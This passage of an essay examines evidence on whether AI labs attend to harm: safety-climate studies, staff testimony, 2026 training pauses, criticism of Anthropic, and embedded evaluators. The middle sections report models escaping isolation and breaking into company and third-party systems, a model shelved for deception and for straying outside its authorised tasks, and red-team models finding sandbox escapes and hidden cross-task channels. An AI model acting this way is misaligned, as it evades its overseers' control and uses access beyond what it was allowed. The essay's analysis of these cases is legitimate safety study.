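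Supervisors in these groups began to talk about safety more often, while those in the comparison groups didn't. Workers wore earplugs more, had fewer minor injuries and gave the safety climate higher scores. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, and it suggests that managers' everyday questions matter. But the result may not carry over to AI research, because colleagues can't see whether someone is thinking about the people in a dataset the way they can see whether someone is wearing earplugs.

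Evidence on reporting is weaker. Beus and colleagues found that groups with a better climate for reporting had fewer injuries later (−0.30), but the finding comes from only three samples, and nobody had assigned some groups to encourage reporting. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to improve its incident reporting system and use new measures of safety. Both recommendations make sense given what went wrong, but one company's response can't show how many accidents such changes prevent.

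Teaching people to speak up may not be enough. In a randomised experiment published in 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues tested a workshop on speaking up with practising anaesthetists. In a simulated operation, those who had taken the workshop were no better at challenging colleagues' questionable decisions than those who hadn't. These doctors knew how to recognise a threat to a patient, so the obstacle was probably the social consequences of objecting, which a short workshop does little to reduce.

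*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* reports that an earlier review of the construction industry found limited evidence that a campaign combining several measures had prevented injuries, and no evidence that legislation had. Few studies were good enough to test legislation, so the review doesn't show that laws don't work. The experiments by Zohar and Raemer suggest that a lab should first change what managers ask about and reward, then teach staff to raise concerns.

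### When the harm falls on outsiders

Most of this research concerns people who could get hurt themselves. A roofer has a personal reason to care about a loose ladder, whereas an AI researcher will probably never meet anyone whom a face-recognition system misidentifies. Hospitals are a better comparison because the harm falls on patients, but nurses see those patients and often learn within days that something went wrong.

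Safety-climate scores seem to predict injuries less well over longer periods. In the studies that Beus and colleagues used to test prediction, researchers counted injuries over an average of about nine months. An AI system may cause harm years after its developers answered a survey, and by then many of them will have changed jobs.

Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that AI labs would need their own survey questions. Questionnaires written for a particular industry were more closely related to safe behaviour than general ones were (0.53 against 0.47). Questions about protective equipment wouldn't apply to a software team, but staff could rate whether managers would delay a release to investigate a possible harm to people outside the company. General questionnaires better predicted near misses and other adverse events (−0.32 against −0.09), so a survey written for AI labs might not predict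 every outcome better.

Factory workers also hear about accidents and can lower their survey ratings in response. AI developers may never learn that their system has hurt strangers, so they could keep giving their lab high scores while the harm continues.

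## What is known about attention to harm inside AI labs?

A factory can compare its safety survey with its accident records, but AI labs rarely have complete records of the harm their systems do to strangers, so it is hard to tell from outside whether their staff look for harm. The obvious starting point would be a validated safety-climate survey, meaning one whose answers are known to be related to safe behaviour or accidents. Outsiders would need to see the response rate, separate results for each team and answers to the same questions every year. The evidence below comes from other sources, such as anonymous interviews, company ratings and decisions to delay a model, and does not show whether any leading lab has published such a survey.

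### What staff have told outsiders

In 2024 the company Gladstone AI wrote a report for the US State Department on the dangers of advanced AI. The company spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024). One person worried that their lab had a "lax approach to safety" because it didn't want to slow down. Another thought their lab was not ready to contain an AI as capable as a human, though the lab believed it might build one soon.

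The employees interviewed had clearly noticed a danger, but the interviews can't show how common such employees were, because worried employees had the most reason to talk. The interviewees and their labs are anonymous, so nobody can compare one lab with another.

The interviews help explain why people in labs don't raise concerns publicly. Many of those who shared concerns expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. So even when outsiders hear nothing from a lab, many of its employees may have noticed a harm and be trying to deal with it from inside.

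Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, said that people working on the newest systems had compared the work to Russian roulette: "we pulled the trigger, and hey, we're fine". NASA's managers had drawn the same false comfort from earlier foam strikes, but these researchers could see the mistake while their labs were still making it.

Two months after the report, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks and to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns. Such statements are more credible than anonymous ones because their signers have something to lose,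 but they come from a handful of people at companies that employ thousands.

There were more resignations and warnings from former researchers in 2026, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The number of public resignations is a poor guide to how many staff are worried. Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees. If 5% are worried enough to leave and one in 20 of those explains why in public, there will be

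4,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 10

public resignations. If only 1% are that worried but one in four speaks out, there will also be ten.

Siddiqui also describes a staff meeting in September 2026 at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. Safety-climate surveys cover what leaders say about safety because staff judge what matters partly by what their leaders bring up. But one meeting may have much less effect than Zohar's experiment, which changed how supervisors talked about safety week after week.

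### Surveys of researchers and grades for companies

Surveys reach many more people than interviews, though their questions usually mention the danger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

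Many AI researchers therefore take the possibility of catastrophe seriously when asked about it. The survey doesn't show whether they think about harm while planning their own projects. A researcher could believe that AI might destroy humanity and never consider whose faces are in a dataset. The answers also date from 2023, and most respondents didn't work at a leading lab. In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed researchers who were closer to the labs, but they spoke to only 25 people and, like the survey, asked about risks.

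Outside organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, also grade the companies. In the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, experts gave none of the seven companies more than a C+. The experts worked from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so the grades mostly reflect policies. A lab can earn credit for publishing a good whistleblowing policy even if its staff are afraid to use it. At Alaska Psychiatric Institute, which had a reporting system, many staff apparently saw reports as a way of blaming them.

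### The pauses and delays of 2026

Labs' decisions are easier to observe than their staff's thoughts. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down somewhat for safety reasons.

| When (2026) | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Its models had attacked another company's systems, and a coming model might be unusually dangerous in cyberattacks |
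| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October | The model fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | The company wanted time to improve security and alignment |

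The August pause followed an incident described in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During internal security tests, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also paused because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", its highest danger category, for cyberattacks. OpenAI also tightened its models' network access and permissions, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.

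OpenAI also changed its rules. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to document their safeguards before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. It trained its most capable models without live internet access and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds.

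Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had apparently been more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees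 to projects such as alignment.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, since a delay can set one lab back a good deal while its rivals carry on.

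### What a pause reveals

A pause after a public incident is weaker evidence of attention to harm than a delay that nothing forced. Suppose half of all labs have attentive leaders, and that after an incident 60% of those labs would pause, as would 40% of the others. A pause then raises the probability that a lab's leaders are attentive from 50% to just 60%. Now suppose that, without an incident, 20% of the attentive labs would delay a model but only 5% of the others would. The probability after a delay is

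(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 80%

Based on these numbers, which are invented, Anthropic's delay seems to deserve more weight than OpenAI's August pause. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own that summer, in which its models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. The delay followed those incidents, even if none of them directly caused it.

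Companies can also have several reasons for a pause. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company in that position may find it easier to slow down. Outsiders can't tell how much safety and the shortage each contributed, so the shortage doesn't show that safety was a pretext.

Even a decision made entirely for safety may reveal little about the staff's attention to harm, because a few executives can make it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. A release could therefore hide a warning that leaders overruled, and a pause could follow from one alarming test result even if hundreds of engineers had never thought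 about the danger.

Somebody at OpenAI had thought to test a model for deception, and the company shelved it because of the results, at some cost. This is evidence that the company attended to a harm it already knew about, but it doesn't show whether anyone would notice a harm for which no test exists.

OpenAI's work on containment comes closer to an organised search for unfamiliar dangers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company set its strongest models to attack the barriers around its own training systems. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Like human security teams, they succeeded by finding problems. But this kind of search won't reveal problems unrelated to containment, such as somebody's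 medical records in a training set.

OpenAI has since argued that labs can't rely on individual restraint. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its view that a lab holding back alone can fall behind its competitors. The company wants labs to agree on capability thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate. It suggests judging whether a model has reached a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. A common measure would make it harder for a lab to claim that its model hasn't reached a threshold. However, perplexity doesn't measure a model's effects on people, and the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be.

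### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

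*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' more specific charges. They say Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitments to pause on its own in February, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. These charges concern the company's conduct, so outsiders can check them against its policies and its dealings with legislators.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, also warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is close to what Bandura called moral justification, but neither the statement nor its long list of signatures is evidence of what Anthropic's staff think. The signatories include safety researchers, people who want AI built as fast as possible, and at least one founder of another AI company, so they presumably object for different reasons.

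The February change matters for judging whether Anthropic's arguments are reasons or excuses, because a promise to stop under stated conditions is one way to tell them apart. A company that withdraws such a promise is harder to believe. Still, nine months later Anthropic chose to delay a model without having promised to.

Amodei's essay, published 12 days after the statement, defends the strategy that the statement attacks. He writes that Anthropic has "made many mistakes" but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

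### How labs describe their mission and their rivals

Amodei begins his case for building the most advanced AI by claiming that its risks depend on how developers build it. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that if careful companies stayed out, the world would lose the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He also argues that a careful company that succeeds can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice.

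He admits a "real tension": a leading lab has more influence over others, but also speeds up the whole field. A simple model shows how much depends on the balance. Suppose other companies' systems would do R units of harm if the lab didn't exist. The lab's example cuts that harm by a share s, its effect on the pace of development raises it by a share a, and its own systems do H units of harm. The lab then reduces total harm only if

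H < R × [1 − (1 − s)(1 + a)]

Suppose a lab's rivals would do 100 units of harm if the lab didn't exist. If the lab raises that harm by 10% by speeding them up, then cuts the total by 30% through its influence on safety, it does good overall as long as its own systems do less than 23 units of harm. If speeding up rivals raises their harm by 40%, the limit falls to 2. Above about 43%, the lab does net harm even if its own systems do none. Nobody has measured either effect, so reasonable people can disagree about whether Anthropic's existence makes AI safer.

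Events in 2026 are consistent with a race to the top but don't prove there was one. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators in September, and OpenAI announced its own in November. But OpenAI's announcement could also have been prompted by a serious incident it had had, or by a White House accord that Amodei notes had called for similar steps. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race.

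In these essays, Amodei writes about races, leads and rivals, but also about cyberattacks, biological weapons and losing control of AI. This complicates the idea that framing AI development as a competition hides its harms. He rejects the interpretation that his company must build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. However, he describes benefits and harms differently. The September essay illustrates AI's benefits with his father's death and his own cancer, but puts the possible damage from a future swarm of AI agents at hundreds of billions of dollars.

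OpenAI's language has also varied. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the company's responsibility as guiding AI's power "toward broad, lasting benefit". In a policy document, OpenAI quotes its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution", treats other labs as partners in setting standards, and discusses when development should slow or stop.

Leaders write such documents for politicians, investors and recruits, so these documents are weak evidence of how an engineer thinks about a dataset. Anthropic's share prospectus is an extreme case. About 100 of its 335 pages concern risks, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), but securities law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, so this discussion of risk, like an impact statement, was prompted by someone else.

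### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders have recently gained a better view of what happens inside AI labs. Amodei's September essay proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, an arrangement some bank supervisors already have. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic already published long risk reports, but in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

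In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

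These arrangements are mainly for assessing models and safeguards. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that such access also suits risks that depend on a company's internal practices, which arguably include its safety climate. Staff might answer an outsider more frankly than they would their own managers, if only the outsider could see the answers.

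Small teams would be a problem. Suppose 10% of the variation in staff's answers comes from differences between teams and the rest from differences between individuals. The reliability of a team's average, from 0 to 1, is then

0.1n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1))

where n is the number of people who answer. With ten answers it is 0.53, and it takes 21 to reach 0.7. A lab could combine several years of answers from a small team, but staff change jobs and the team's habits may change with them. Publishing results for small teams could also expose who had complained.

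Evaluators could measure attention more directly by reading project plans that teams wrote before any safety review. They would list the harms they see in each project and calculate what share of them the team had already mentioned. That share probably overstates how much the team noticed, because both groups will find the obvious harms and both may miss less obvious ones. It could also be too low, since engineers don't write down everything they think. Knowing that evaluators will read their plans will also prompt staff to think about harms, so the most informative plans are those they wrote before the evaluators arrived.
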